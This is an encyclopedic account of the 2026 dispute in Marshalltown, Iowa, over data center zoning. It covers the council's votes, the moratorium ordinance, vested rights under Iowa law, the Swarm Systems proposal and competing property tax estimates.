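# The dispute over data center rules in Marshalltown, Iowa, June to December 2026

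## How Marshalltown regulated data centers before the dispute

On November 23, 2026, the city council of Marshalltown, Iowa, voted unanimously to extend its data center moratorium, a temporary pause on accepting or approving applications, by 60 days to January 22, 2027. The Times Republican's *Council passes second reading of data center zoning ordinance* (2026) reports that at the same meeting the council approved a new zoning ordinance for data centers in the second of three required votes. It also voted 4-3 to remove the proposed overlay districts, which were mapped areas where extra rules would have applied on top of the ordinary zoning.

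Marshalltown is a manufacturing city in central Iowa, where the meatpacker JBS, the heating and cooling company Lennox and the valve maker Emerson have large plants. Data centers came before the city council in June 2026, and much of the argument that followed was about who in city government would decide on a company's request to build one. Under the zoning code then in force, the elected council usually would not make that decision.

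### The council, the boards and the Chamber

The seven councilors are Sue Cahill, Melisa Fonseca, Mark Mitchell, Greg Nichols, Jeff Schneider, Gary Thompson and Marco Yepez-Gomez. Mayor Mike Ladehoff runs the meetings. In most Iowa cities the mayor has no vote on council business, according to the Iowa League of Cities' *Voting Requirements and Regulations*. Marshalltown's tallies are consistent with this, since they include only the seven councilors' votes.

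Clayton Ender, the city's assistant director of housing and community development, did much of the explaining in 2026. Ender is also the zoning administrator, who processes applications, determines how the code applies to them and, on the more consequential ones, makes a recommendation to an appointed body.

The Planning and Zoning Commission, which Jon Boston chairs, drafts zoning rules and recommends them to the council, but its advice is not binding. "We have the final say," Thompson said at a commission meeting in July, according to the Times Republican's *P&Z Commission kicks off discussion on timeline for data center rules*. The commission appears to have seven seats, because *P&Z Commission recommends approval of comprehensive plan* (Maharry, 2026) reports a 5-0 vote in August with one member absent and another who had resigned.

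Individual cases go to the Board of Adjustment. Under the City of Marshalltown's *Article I* (2022), the part of the zoning code on review bodies, the mayor appoints the board's five unpaid members to five-year terms with the council's approval, and no more than two of them may also sit on the commission. Appeals of the board's decisions go to court, not to the council.

The city recruits companies through an economic development contract with the Marshalltown Area Chamber of Commerce, a business organization whose president and chief executive is John Hall. Hall's staff deal with interested companies before any application is filed and report to the city each quarter, as Maharry noted in *Marshalltown city council passes first reading of data center moratorium* (2026).

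### Megawatts and cooling water

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses servers that store and process information for users elsewhere. The servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs a cooling system as well as a power supply.

Ender described the types of data centers at a public roundtable in August 2026. An enterprise facility typically serves one company or institution and may be only a server room. A co-location facility rents space and computing capacity to several customers. Large technology companies build hyperscale facilities, which can cover hundreds of acres in several phases. Small facilities draw several megawatts (millions of watts), while the largest campuses can draw gigawatts (billions of watts). Bradstream's *City official provides information on various types of data centers* (2026) reports that Ender put little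 weight on the labels because companies use them inconsistently. Ender said a city learns more from acreage, floor area, and electricity and water use, all of which it can measure.

At the roundtable, the city handed out a list of 12 Iowa data center campuses, which vary widely in size. Cologix, in Cedar Falls, has about 12,000 square feet of building on 4 acres. Meta's campus in Altoona has 3.7 million square feet on 613 acres, and QTS, in Cedar Rapids, has 2.8 million square feet on 616 acres.

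In July, Councilor Yepez-Gomez had told the commission that Emerson's data center on Governor Road in Marshalltown drew about 2 to 4 megawatts and a campus in Cedar Rapids 1,000 megawatts, which he called 250 times larger. That multiple uses the top of his range for Emerson; the bottom gives 500. Even the 2-megawatt figure may be too high. A broker's listing on the property site Crexi, apparently for the same building, describes a former data center with 1 megawatt of capacity and the ability to expand, although its other figures, 12,000 square feet at 150 watts per square foot, multiply out to 1.8 megawatts. By any of these figures, the Cedar Rapids campus is far larger. At 1,000 megawatts, it would use more than the 720-megawatt capacity of the Bobcat Energy Center, a generation project of the utility Alliant Energy in the Marshalltown area.

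A data center's water use depends more on its cooling technology than on the size of its building. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid between the servers and equipment that releases the heat, so it needs little new water after the first fill. Evaporative systems remove heat by evaporating water, which the operator has to keep replacing. Adiabatic cooling is a type of evaporative cooling that chills air by evaporating water into it, often only in hot weather and to support another system. Ender said at the roundtable that evaporation uses more water and less electricity, while a closed loop may use less water and more electricity. A rule that forces developers to save water can therefore raise their data centers' power demand.

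### How a data center became a "major utility"

Marshalltown's zoning code has a table that lists land uses in rows and zoning districts in columns. A letter in each cell shows whether a use is allowed in that district by right (without discretionary approval, if the project meets the written standards), with limitations, with a special use permit, or not at all. A special use permit is case-by-case permission for a use that the code does not allow automatically. The table in the City of Marshalltown's *Chapter 156* (2022), the version that went to the council in April 2022, has no row for data centers.

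If a use is not listed in the table, the code leaves the first decision to the zoning administrator, who may authorize the use if it fits a defined category or is functionally the same as a listed use. A use that meets neither condition is prohibited. The code suggests fifteen criteria for making the match, including floor space, traffic, noise and number of employees. The criteria do not include water consumption or electricity demand, but the administrator may consider other factors.

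Ender judged that a data center most resembled a major utility. The City of Marshalltown's *Article M* (2022), which contains the code's definitions, describes major utilities as public or private infrastructure serving the general community. It lists substations, power plants, telephone exchanges, water tanks, water treatment plants and other uses that meet the definition "according to the Zoning Administrator." Data centers fit this description loosely. A co-location facility has something in common with a telephone exchange, but a hyperscale campus serving a single technology company is harder to describe as infrastructure for the general community.

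The table requires a special use permit for major utilities in every district, from farmland and low-density housing to general industry. Because data centers were classified as major utilities, a developer could apply to build one anywhere in the city but always needed a permit. If Ender had found that data centers were closer to light industry, the same table would have allowed them by right in the general industrial district and barred them from residential districts.

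### Who decided, and on what grounds

Ender explained the permit process to the council on July 13, according to the Times Republican's *Marshalltown city council reverses course, OKs four-month data center moratorium*. City staff would review an application, the Planning and Zoning Commission would make a recommendation, and the Board of Adjustment would make the final decision.

The 2022 text is inconsistent about who decides special use requests. The legend to the use table lists the commission and the city council as the bodies that may approve a special use after a public hearing. The section on permit standards assigns the review to the zoning administrator, the commission and the Board of Adjustment, and Article I also sends special use requests to the board. Most of the text supports Ender's reading, and neither the mayor nor any councilor is on record disputing it, but a resident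 who read the legend first could reasonably have concluded that the council had a vote.

According to Ender, the council would see an application only if the developer asked for tax or other financial incentives, though it would also have to approve any annexation of land outside the city limits and any rezoning. The rezoning vote was a weak check inside the city because major utilities were already eligible in every district. The annexation vote was potentially a stronger check because one site under discussion lay along Shady Oaks Road, just outside the limits. Ender cautioned that approving an annexation "does not constitute approving a data center."

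The council also could not easily give itself a say by requiring a development agreement, a contract in which a city and a developer set the terms for one project. Ender said the code had no mechanism for requiring one, and the city's lawyers saw a risk that a court would find the requirement "arbitrary and capricious," the legal phrase for official action without a reasoned basis.

Despite the missing row in the table, the Board of Adjustment had to consider several standards before granting a special use permit: whether the project would diminish the use of surrounding properties, whether it was compatible with its neighbors in scale, noise and lighting, and whether public services were adequate. The last standard includes water and electricity, which must be available "without the reduction of services to any existing uses." The board could also attach conditions to reduce harm to nearby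 properties and recall a permit for further review if the use became a nuisance.

Thompson and Ladehoff disagreed about how far the board could go in refusing a data center outright. Thompson said in August that he trusted its members to deny an application while the city was still writing new rules. Ladehoff answered that they could apply only existing ordinances and could not act on personal feelings. Thompson replied that the board had recently turned down a fence. The text of the standards supports Ladehoff, because it gives the board grounds to refuse a particular project but no authority to refuse data centers as a class. But standards as open as "compatible" leave the board's five members considerable discretion.

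### What the code measured

The old code had few numerical limits that would have restricted a data center. The clearest was a noise limit of 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The zoning chapter contains no decibel figures and refers to the city's separate noise chapter, which requires readings from a calibrated meter that meets national standards.

The noise that worries neighbors often comes from cooling equipment, and Ender told the roundtable that a data center could make such noise and still fall below the decibel limit. Part of the reason is how meters weight sound. The City of Marshalltown's *Noise Permit Application* states its levels in A-weighted decibels, the usual measure, which gives little weight to low-frequency sound. A C-weighted measurement gives it more weight and so picks up more of a low hum.

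The code also limited vibration, by frequency and by the type of district next door. It did not cap water or electricity use in any zoning district. Ender said on July 13 that existing rules on setbacks, the distances a building must keep from its property lines, would apply. Three days later, Ender said there were no specific setback requirements for data centers. Both statements can be true, because a data center would have had to meet the ordinary setbacks of its district, with nothing added for its size or machinery.

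### The 15-megawatt project

The council had considered one earlier data center proposal, from the Chicago company Boost Run LLC, in February 2024. The Times Republican's *Council votes down data center moratorium* reported that the council had approved the 15-megawatt facility in the new industrial park on Edgewood Road, but that the project "never got off the ground."

The Times Republican's *Council moves forward with selling first Edgewood Industrial Park lot* (2024) shows that the council voted on a land sale, so "approved" overstates what happened. Boost Run had offered the full asking price of $279,979 for 7.567 acres, and the council accepted 7-0, giving the company 60 days for due diligence before any sale. The council voted because the city was selling the lot, and the vote did not involve the permit route Ender later described.

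Hall told the councilors that Boost Run would lease out parts of the building for high-volume data work, which would make it a co-location facility under the terms Ender later used. He expected about 12 well-paid jobs, some of them remote. When Mitchell asked whether the city had enough water, Hall said the cooling system used air and the company needed water only for toilets and hand washing. No member of the public commented. Thompson, who had opposed the road extension that opened up the industrial park, said he had been wrong. Ladehoff, then a councilor, said the decision was "paying off already."

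### Three readings, or six votes

The council had to pass an ordinance to change any of these rules. Section 380.3 of the Iowa Code, *Two considerations before final passage* (2023), ordinarily requires a council to consider and vote on a proposed ordinance at two meetings before the one at which it finally passes. Cities call these three votes readings, and an ordinance that falls short at any of them is defeated. A resolution needs only a majority at a single meeting.

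The council can skip the remaining readings if at least three-fourths "of all of the members" agree in a recorded vote. On Marshalltown's seven-member council, that takes six votes. Because the statute counts all members, not only those present, an absence has the same effect as a no vote, and any two councilors can keep the council from passing an ordinance in fewer than three meetings. In August, four councilors voted to put the moratorium into force immediately and three voted against. Mayor Ladehoff announced that the motion had passed, and City Administrator Carol Webb corrected him.

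In July, Ender presented the commission with a schedule that put the three readings of the new data center rules on October 26, November 9 and November 23. The moratorium was due to expire on the day of the third reading, which left the city little room for delay.

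## From rejection to a four-month moratorium, June to August 2026

On June 22, 2026, Councilor Marco Yepez-Gomez asked the council to pause data center approvals, citing inquiries since March about building one in Marshalltown. The council refused, but three weeks later it agreed to a shorter pause, which became law six weeks after that. By then, only Jeff Schneider was still voting against it. The tallies below give the yes votes first.

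| Meeting | Motion | Result | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Limit the proposed moratorium to six months | Failed 3-4 | Fonseca, Mitchell, Yepez-Gomez | Cahill, Nichols, Schneider, Thompson |
| June 22 | Adopt the moratorium with no fixed end date | Failed 2-5 | Mitchell, Yepez-Gomez | Cahill, Fonseca, Nichols, Schneider, Thompson |
| June 22 | Ask the Planning and Zoning Commission for rules, without a moratorium | Failed 3-4 | Fonseca, Mitchell, Yepez-Gomez | Cahill, Nichols, Schneider, Thompson |
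| June 22 | Work with the Chamber on development agreements | Passed 6-1 | All others | Yepez-Gomez |
| July 13 | Add a four-month moratorium to a motion on zoning rules | Passed 5-2 | All others | Nichols, Schneider |
| July 13 | Adopt the amended motion | Passed 5-2 | All others | Nichols, Schneider |
| July 27 | Set a public hearing for August 10 | Passed 5-2 | All others | Nichols, Schneider |
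| August 10 | First reading of the moratorium ordinance | Passed 6-1 | All others | Schneider |
| August 10 | Waive the second and third readings | Failed 4-3 (six votes needed) | Cahill, Fonseca, Nichols, Yepez-Gomez | Mitchell, Schneider, Thompson |
| August 24 | Second reading | Passed 5-1 (Fonseca unable to vote) | All others | Schneider |
| August 24 | Waive the third reading | Passed 6-0 (Fonseca unable to vote) | All others | None |

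### June 22: the council chooses negotiation

Yepez-Gomez initially suggested a two-year pause. He wanted the Planning and Zoning Commission to review the city's ordinances in that time and to consider a permanent ban on data centers above 10 megawatts. The Times Republican reported him as saying that the council had just discussed how to regulate chickens, yet it had no rules for "the biggest development that's going to happen this decade."

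John Hall of the Chamber, local data center developer Jarrod Ulery, and a representative of Alliant Energy spoke in support of the industry. Several residents backed a pause or raised concerns about costs and quality of life. Afterward, in a letter to the newspaper titled *Data centers*, Bolar (2026) objected that the Chamber and Alliant both stood to gain from a data center and that the council had heard from no one at the water works.

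Clayton Ender, the zoning administrator, advised the council that a moratorium with a stated end date would be easier to defend legally. Yepez-Gomez then proposed a six-month limit, which the council rejected 4-3. That vote concerned only the length, though the newspaper later described it as a vote against a six-month moratorium. The moratorium itself, now without a time limit, lost by a wider margin because Melisa Fonseca, who had supported the six-month limit, voted against it.

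Fonseca then proposed requesting the zoning rules without the pause, but the same four councilors defeated that too. Schneider's motion on development agreements passed easily. Mayor Mike Ladehoff, who was absent, had recommended much the same approach in writing. Under what he called "the Cedar Rapids model," the city would settle specific terms with each developer before approving construction.

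### Why the city could not enforce the policy

The policy lasted three weeks. On July 13 Ender told the council that the zoning code gave staff no way to enforce it.

A development agreement is a contract and needs the developer's consent, so the city has leverage only when the developer wants something the city is free to refuse, such as a tax incentive or city land. A company with its own site inside the city limits would need neither, only a special use permit from the Board of Adjustment. If the city had withheld permits from data centers until they signed, without demanding the same of other major utilities, it would have been treating one kind of applicant differently with no rule providing for it. Ender warned that the city had to avoid "targeting a single user" in this way.

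The council could have written a requirement into the code, but on June 22 it had also refused to ask the commission for new rules. Ender said the two decisions gave staff "conflicting information," which was why the subject was back on the agenda.

Hall offered a looser arrangement on July 13, saying he would support asking developers to come before the council at the start of the process. If one went around that system, he would probably ask for a moratorium himself, because the city could no longer "trust the business community," the Times Republican reported. His plan depended on developers' cooperation, and the city would have learned that a company was not cooperating only after the company had applied.

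Layne Pieri, a resident who founded a pro-moratorium Facebook page, had objected to the June policy on different grounds. In the Times-Republican column *Marshalltown is negotiating before it sets the rules* (2026), Pieri argued that a city without standards starts asking what it can get from the company it is negotiating with instead of what its standards should be. Pieri conceded that dealing with projects one at a time "keeps the door open," and thought the city could still set basic standards quickly without a formal pause.

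Bob Higgins argued the opposite in a letter that the council heard on June 22. He wrote that a city cannot negotiate road funding, tax agreements or water rates "with a developer you told to stay away." The moratorium Marshalltown eventually adopted let city staff keep talking to developers and barred them only from accepting applications. Higgins's objection would have been serious if the moratorium had ended all contact.

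### July 13: four months

By the July 13 meeting, the councilors had learned that their June policy had no legal mechanism behind it and that a data center could win approval without coming before them. Public comment had also shifted, and almost every speaker was now critical of data centers.

Gary Thompson asked Ender how long new rules would take. Ender said three to four months if the city included public engagement. Schneider asked why it would take even three, and Ender answered that most of the time would go to the public notices, hearings and readings that state law requires.

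Fonseca moved to have staff prepare zoning amendments with the city attorney and the Chamber's economic development team. The amendments would cover setbacks, noise, generators and other matters, including criteria for development agreements, which would have supplied the missing rule. Yepez-Gomez proposed adding a four-month pause to her motion. An earlier proposal for a pause had failed 4-3, but this one passed 5-2 because Thompson and Sue Cahill switched their votes to support it.

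### The case for waiting and the case against

Thompson gave his reasons two weeks later, when the moratorium came back to the council. He said he did not necessarily oppose a data center but wanted the rules in place first. Once the council had agreed on them, he said, he would have no grounds to vote against a project that met them. According to Maharry in *Data center deja vu*, he also said that "four months is nothing" and that no one was going to build a data center in that time anyway.

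Zachary Hamilton, who lives on Shady Oaks Road beside one of the sites under discussion, argued that developers would benefit too. He told the council on August 10 that in his job at Emerson, the valve orders that moved fastest were the ones that arrived clearly defined. Pieri said at the same meeting that nearly 400 residents had signed a petition for the moratorium.

Other supporters also objected to data centers themselves. Mark Mitchell called them "environmentally damaging" and doubted that they would bring many permanent jobs. Yepez-Gomez cited a poll in which 72 percent of Americans did not want a data center in their community, and on July 16 he told the commission that he would accept only smaller enterprise facilities, the Times Republican reported. Opponents who suspected that the pause might lead to a ban on large projects had some reason to, since the pause's original sponsor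 had proposed considering one.

The best argument against the moratorium was about timing. In the Times-Republican's *Some thoughts on the data center moratorium proposal* (2026), Tom Deimerly, a former director of Marshall County Development, recalled talks with companies looking for data center sites. He wrote that Marshalltown kept coming up as a candidate but kept losing because Alliant did not offer a competitive electricity rate. He now thought that expansions at Alliant and the water works put the city in an unusually good position. He did not know whether a data center would be right for Marshalltown and wanted serious analysis of the environmental effects, but he told the council that a moratorium was "a closed door" rather than a way to do that analysis.

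Schneider made the financial case for data centers, estimating with "rough math" that every $1 billion of development would bring about $1 million to the city's general fund, $1 million to the school district, $400,000 to the county and $200,000 to the community college. He expected 50 to 250 permanent jobs, while Mitchell recalled hearing seven. Annie Grieshop, a former Microsoft employee from rural Melbourne, disputed the projected tax revenue, saying data centers in most towns pay no sales, use or even property tax. Schneider said Marshalltown would offer developers no tax incentives. Hall stressed the construction work, which he said could last 10 to 12 years and let local tradespeople work close to home.

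Greg Nichols was more worried about who paid for a data center's power than about how much it used. He said on July 27 that Alliant had committed not to raise rates through 2029 and that data centers had to cover their own costs. Alliant's representative had told the council in June that base rates would hold through 2030. A resident, April Long, asked what would happen to rates after the commitment ended.

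Joe Carter, the chief executive of the MARSHALLTOWN Company, a local manufacturer, questioned the need for a moratorium. If the city would write its rules so quickly that the moratorium blocked no one, he asked supporters, "why would you have a moratorium then?" He said that even a short delay could send a company elsewhere, citing his experience of building a plant in Kansas City, Kansas. An August letter in the Times-Republican (2026) predicted that developers of every kind would avoid Marshalltown for a long time.

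The answer to Carter's question is that a pause can be worth having even if it probably blocks no one, because a single application approved under the old rules could commit the city to a very large project for decades. Whether that protection justified the risk of losing investment depended on how developers would react. The best evidence on this came from Hall, who had opposed the moratorium. He told the council on August 10 that the Chamber had five data center prospects, three of them active, and that he believed it could manage a short moratorium without endangering any current prospect. Two weeks later he urged the council to pass it. Swarm Systems, a company that hoped to build in the city's industrial park, also said it supported the pause. By late August, therefore, the moratorium looked unlikely to drive away projects already under discussion. Damage to the city's reputation among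 companies that had not yet called is much harder to observe, and neither side offered evidence of it.

### August: from a motion to an ordinance

City staff had first planned for the council to adopt the moratorium by resolution, with a single vote on July 27. The city's lawyers then advised that only an ordinance would be enforceable. An ordinance required a public hearing and three readings, so on July 27 the council could only schedule the hearing.

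City Administrator Carol Webb planned to recommend that the council save time by waiving the second and third readings on August 10. The commission supported this plan 6-0 on August 6. Its chairman, Jon Boston, explained that a waiver would stop a developer from applying between the first and third readings, according to Maharry in *P&Z Commission unanimously recommends four-month data center moratorium*.

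The plan failed because two supporters of the moratorium voted against hurrying it. Thompson said residents "shouldn't be shortchanged" of the chance to speak at two more meetings, and Mitchell also voted no. Nichols, who had opposed the moratorium in July, voted for the first reading "with regret" and then voted to put it into force at once. Most of the residents who spoke that night supported the moratorium, and one audience member complained that everyone there had wanted it passed that day. "You should've talked to your councilman," Nichols replied, in Maharry's account.

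The margin was even tighter on August 24. Waiving the third reading required six votes, and only six councilors could vote because Fonseca, who was attending remotely, had communication problems. Schneider had just voted against the second reading but voted for the waiver. Without his vote, the council would have had to wait until September 14. Maharry reported in *City council passes second and third readings of data center moratorium* that Hall had urged the waiver earlier in the discussion, if only to spare people another evening on the subject.

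The ordinance stopped the city from accepting or processing applications for new data centers and for substantial expansions of existing ones. Its definition of "development approval" covered zoning amendments, special use permits, site plans and building permits, according to Citizen Portal's *Marshalltown council approves first reading of temporary data-center moratorium* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August 10 meeting. Maintenance, repairs and land annexation could continue. The council could extend the moratorium once by resolution, for up to 60 days.

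The ordinance's number is almost certainly 15123, as Citizen Portal reports, although Grieshop's *Ordinance 15321*, a newspaper column published on the day of the first reading, reverses the last three digits. Legal notices in the Times-Republican's *Ordinance 15116 to Amend the Code of Ordinances, City of Marshalltown, Iowa* (2026) show that the council passed ordinances 15115, 15116 and 15118 on April 27. Citizen Portal's *Council approves several business licenses and advances multiple ordinances* (2026) gives 15122 for a livestock ordinance that had its third reading on August 10, so the next number would be 15123. Citizen Portal makes mistakes too (it puts the threshold for waiving readings at 70 percent instead of three-fourths), but its number for this ordinance fits the city's sequence.

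### A four-month moratorium with 88 days left to run

The ordinance became law on August 27, when the city published it as a legal notice. It was still due to expire on November 23, a date staff had calculated from the July 13 motion. That period was 133 days, ten days longer than four months, but the city had no enforceable moratorium for the first 45. This left 88 days, slightly less than three months, before the 60-day extension in November.

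On August 10, Grieshop asked whether the pause was already in effect, since Ender said its term had started in July. Ender answered that, according to the city attorney, it was "not enforceable until it is adopted as an ordinance." On August 24, Grieshop and another speaker, Mark Eaton, questioned whether the city could lawfully count the term from July. One of them, apparently Eaton, called it "Schrodinger's Moratorium," after the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead, and told the council to change the name or live up to it. Eaton asked how the city was "not getting yourself in hot water in either direction."

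Ender replied that the lawyers' opinion had come after the July motion, which he had believed was enough to create a moratorium. He also thought the commission still had time to write the rules by November. The council did not change the end date, though a later one would have allowed more time for the new rules.

Eaton's two directions carried different risks. If the city had turned away an application before August 27 by citing a moratorium that did not yet exist, the developer could have objected. Residents had reason to expect four months of protection, but the ordinance as passed guaranteed them less than three. The shorter period is hard to challenge in court, because an ordinance with a stated expiry date binds no one after that date, whatever people call it. The Times-Republican (2026) reported that in September Grieshop cited the city's experience to Marshall County officials as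 a mistake to avoid and advised them to state clearly when their own moratorium would start and end.

### Whether an early applicant could claim the old rules

The 45-day gap also raised the worry that a developer might apply before August 27 and then claim a vested right to build under the old code. A vested right is one that a later change in the law cannot take away.

On July 27, Pieri asked the council about active data center applications between July 13 and August 10, and Ladehoff answered "yes" without elaborating. Pieri asked what the request was and whether the city was processing it or evaluating it for vested rights, and the answer was "no." Webb said the meeting was not the right forum and offered to answer him afterward. Pieri then asked whether someone who applied in that period could claim vested rights. Webb said of his questions, "Council will not be answering them at this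 time."

The mayor's "yes" was probably a mistake or a loose reference to companies that had made contact. Later in the same meeting, Ladehoff told Grieshop that the city had heard from data center companies but had nothing formal before it. Webb told the newspaper the next day that no developer had formally applied to the city to build a data center, and Ender repeated on August 10 that no one had filed a proposal. When asked about annexation near Shady Oaks Road on August 27, the day the moratorium took effect, Ender said that "nothing has been submitted to the city" (Maharry, 2026, *Marshall County Zoning Commission unanimously recommends six-month data center moratorium*).

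Webb also said she meant to close the gap before the Board of Adjustment's next meeting on August 18. If the council passed a moratorium on August 10 and published it within the week, the board could not approve a data center at that meeting. Ender had told the commission that he saw no "practical path" to an approval, but he was assuming that the council would waive the later readings. When the waiver failed, the August 18 meeting fell inside the gap. Even then, a developer who filed on August 11 would have had to complete the whole permit process, including a public hearing, within a week.

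Ender told the commission on August 6 that the moratorium would apply to pending applications while it was in force, and left the rest of the vested rights question to the city attorney. Maharry reports no answer from the attorney. The Iowa Supreme Court had answered most of the question that April in a case about wind turbines. Worthwhile Wind, a developer, said it had spent about $2.8 million on a project in Worth County and signed leases with more than 100 landowners, but it had never applied for a permit to build the turbines. The county then imposed a moratorium and wrote new rules.

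Writing for the court in *Worthwhile Wind LLC vs. Worth County Board of Supervisors*, McDonald (2026) held that the company had no vested right to finish under the old law. Iowa courts apply the zoning law in force when the government makes its decision, and a developer is exempt from a later change only if it has spent substantial sums in reliance on a valid permit or similar formal approval. McDonald contrasted this with the minority of states where rights can vest as soon as a developer files a complete application.

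Under that ruling, filing early in Marshalltown would not have been enough to keep a project under the old rules. An applicant would have needed to get a permit from the Board of Adjustment before August 27 and then to spend heavily in reliance on it. An application still pending on that date would have been put on hold, and the new rules would have applied to it once the council adopted them.

A developer could also have tried to show that the city had acted in bad faith, which in Iowa requires proof of both illegality and an improper purpose. The court did not find bad faith in Worth County, even though the county's moratorium resolution had mentioned "a wind energy company" and Worthwhile was the only one active there. Hall's list had five prospects, so a company would have struggled to show that Marshalltown had singled it out. The court split 6-1, according to the Iowa Legislative Services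 Agency's *Iowa Supreme Court Decision*, with Justice McDermott arguing in dissent that a developer should not need a permit where the existing law did not require one. That reasoning would not have helped an applicant in Marshalltown, where a data center needed a special use permit in every district.

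## The Swarm Systems proposal and the city's contacts with developers

About half an hour after the council passed the moratorium on August 24, Swarm Systems chief executive Amir Atefi presented a plan for a data center in the city's Edgewood Industrial Park. Councilor Gary Thompson objected before Atefi began. He predicted that the lawyers would call the item a discussion of land, "but it's about land for a data center," and he thought it violated the "intent and spirit" of the moratorium, Maharry reported. The ordinance barred only applications, so companies could still talk to the city.

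Atefi wanted an option on 21 acres of city-owned land near the JBS plant, so that Swarm could study the site's power supply, environment and engineering at its own expense. He said he was not asking for permission to build and that he supported the moratorium.

### One building near JBS

Jarrod Ulery, who had called the moratorium "very alarming" in June, introduced Atefi as his partner on the project. Ulery is a master electrician from Le Grand who built Marshall County's first bitcoin mining facility, according to the Times-Republican's *A place to learn* (2026). He described Swarm's plan as a small data center for AI inference, which means running finished AI models for users rather than training new ones.

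The building would be a single story of 125,000 square feet, about the size of a Home Depot. Atefi said roughly 20 buildings that size would fit inside one hyperscale project. He put the investment at about $345 million and promised 50 to 60 permanent jobs with a six-figure average salary. In his best case, construction would start in the second quarter of 2027 and the center would open by the end of 2028.

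Cooling water would circulate in a closed loop for about ten years after the first fill. Atefi expected the whole site to use less than 500,000 gallons a year, or under 1,400 gallons a day. He said the plant and its neighbors already produced around 50 decibels of noise, and that the data center could meet the existing limits for industrial areas. Maharry's two reports on the meeting don't include the building's electricity demand, which would be a better indicator of its effect on the grid than its floor area.

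In a late November column in the Times-Republican, *Marshalltown needs to kick the ball* (2026), Mike Schlesinger, a supporter of the proposal, gave the building's size as 150,000 square feet, a fifth more than Atefi had presented. His figures for the investment and tax revenue matched Atefi's.

### Questions about the company

Atefi had no tenant but expected one from what he called the "S&P 493," large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. He gave Principal, JPMorgan Chase and Pfizer as examples. When Leigh Bauder, a resident, asked for the names of his investors, Atefi said they were mainly the country's largest private equity firms.

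Maharry reports in *Prospective Marshalltown data center developer fields questions from council, public* that Atefi said his team had built about three gigawatts of data centers, but that Swarm was new and had none of its own operating. "Data centers are not new to us. Small ones are," he said. He listed 270 megawatts in Illinois, 600 megawatts in Texas, a project in Phoenix and some smaller ones in California. The newspaper gives the Phoenix project as 370 gigawatts, which must be a slip for megawatts. With that correction, the three large projects total 1,240 megawatts, less than half of what he claimed, though he may not have listed everything.

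Councilor Mark Mitchell asked about other places where Swarm had worked. Atefi said a project in Marshfield, Missouri, had stopped in May because the landowner sold the site to someone else after giving Swarm exclusive rights under a letter of intent. He said the new buyer had graded the land without permits. April Long, a Marshalltown resident, told the audience to read the Marshfield newspaper and said the data center there would have 15 employees. That is well short of 50 to 60, but it is unclear from Atefi's account whether her number referred to Swarm's project or the other buyer's.

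Erin Carpenter, another resident, asked why Swarm did not wait for the moratorium to end, and worried that buying early would give it vested rights. City Attorney Steve Leidinger answered that such rights arise only after explicit government approval, as the Iowa Supreme Court had held in April. Carpenter also called the presentation "Power Point promises" with no legal force. She was right that nothing Atefi said about water, jobs or landscaping bound Swarm. Only the zoning code, a permit condition or a contract could do that. Maggie Valentine told Atefi that his plan sounded "as good as we could hope for," if true, and that he could best prove it by waiting for the regulations.

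### Testing the $3 million tax estimate

Atefi estimated that the data center would pay $3 million a year in property tax, and said Swarm would not ask for tax incentives. Jon Boston, who chairs the Planning and Zoning Commission, argued in the Times-Republican's *Why a data center would be good for Marshalltown* (2026) that the money mattered to the city because Iowa limits the growth of taxes on existing property to 2 percent. He wrote that the council had to move funds around the previous year to make the accounts work.

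Councilor Jeff Schneider's rule of thumb from July gives a much smaller sum. His figures add up to $2.6 million a year for every $1 billion invested, or about $900,000 for Swarm's $345 million. Atefi's estimate works out to about $8.7 million per $1 billion, more than three times as much. Schneider was the council's strongest supporter of data centers, so he had no obvious reason to underestimate.

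Schlesinger's column divides the $3 million among local governments, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| Recipient | Schneider's rule, per $1 billion | Swarm's estimate, as Schlesinger divides it | The same, scaled to $1 billion | Ratio to Schneider's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | $1 million (general fund only) | $1 million | $2.9 million | 2.9 |
| School district | $1 million | $1.3 million | $3.8 million | 3.8 |
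| County | $400,000 | $750,000 | $2.2 million | 5.4 |
| Community college | $200,000 | Not given | | |
| Total | $2.6 million | $3.05 million | $8.8 million | 3.4 |

Iowa's property tax exemptions for equipment probably explain much of the gap. The state taxes land and buildings but has long exempted computers, and the exemption for large data centers also covers much of their cooling and electrical equipment. The computers in an AI data center can cost more than everything else combined, so the tax per dollar invested depends heavily on whether the investment figure includes them.

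If, for illustration, local taxes totaled 3.5 percent of a property's taxable value, Swarm would need about $86 million of taxable land and buildings, a quarter of its investment, to owe $3 million. At the same rate, Schneider's rule would imply that only about 7 percent of a project is taxable. Both shares are plausible if Schneider was thinking of a hyperscale campus full of its owner's servers and Atefi was pricing a building whose tenant would supply the servers. Neither man is on record saying so, and Maharry's reports do not break the $345 million down into building and equipment.

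The exemption cannot explain the whole difference, because it would raise every recipient's share by the same factor, and the factors in the table range from 2.9 to 5.4. Some of this variation arises because Schneider counted only the city's general fund, while Iowa cities also levy property tax for debt and employee benefits. He called his figures "rough math," and the two figures for the county's share in particular look too far apart for both to be right.

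The exemption is also relevant to July's argument over taxes, in which Annie Grieshop doubted that data centers pay much and Schneider ruled out local incentives. A company can decline every local incentive and still benefit from exemptions in state law, though it would owe tax on its land and building. The expected assessed value of Swarm's building would help the council estimate the revenue. Without it, $3 million remains the developer's own estimate, and about $900,000 is a friendly councilor's calculation.

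### Alliant Energy's interest

Alliant Energy would sell power to the data center, and the utility's 720-megawatt Bobcat Energy Center was a large part of the case for building in Marshalltown. In the letter that the council heard in June, Bob Higgins called Alliant's expansion "our biggest new asset" and said a moratorium would trade it away.

Kiley Miller, who works on Alliant's data center team, told the council at the same meeting that large customers must cover their own costs and pay for the system upgrades they need. He said the expectation of such customers had helped the company hold its base rates through 2030, and that growing demand "helps utilities manage rates over time," the Times Republican reported. The reasoning is that a utility has large fixed costs, which higher sales spread over more units of electricity. Those fixed costs also give Alliant a direct interest in attracting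 data centers, especially while it is adding power plants. In July the company wrote to the council that a moratorium could discourage development.

Residents doubted that the data centers would bear the costs themselves. Layne Pieri said in June that the costs should not "roll quietly downhill onto existing ratepayers" and asked for that commitment in writing. The Times Republican reported that Roberto Gonzalez urged the council in July to consider the people of Marshalltown and not only businesses and Alliant. Schlesinger thought state regulation settled the matter. He wrote that the Iowa Utilities Commission oversees Alliant and that, under the "cost-to-serve principle", a large customer pays for the infrastructure that serves it.

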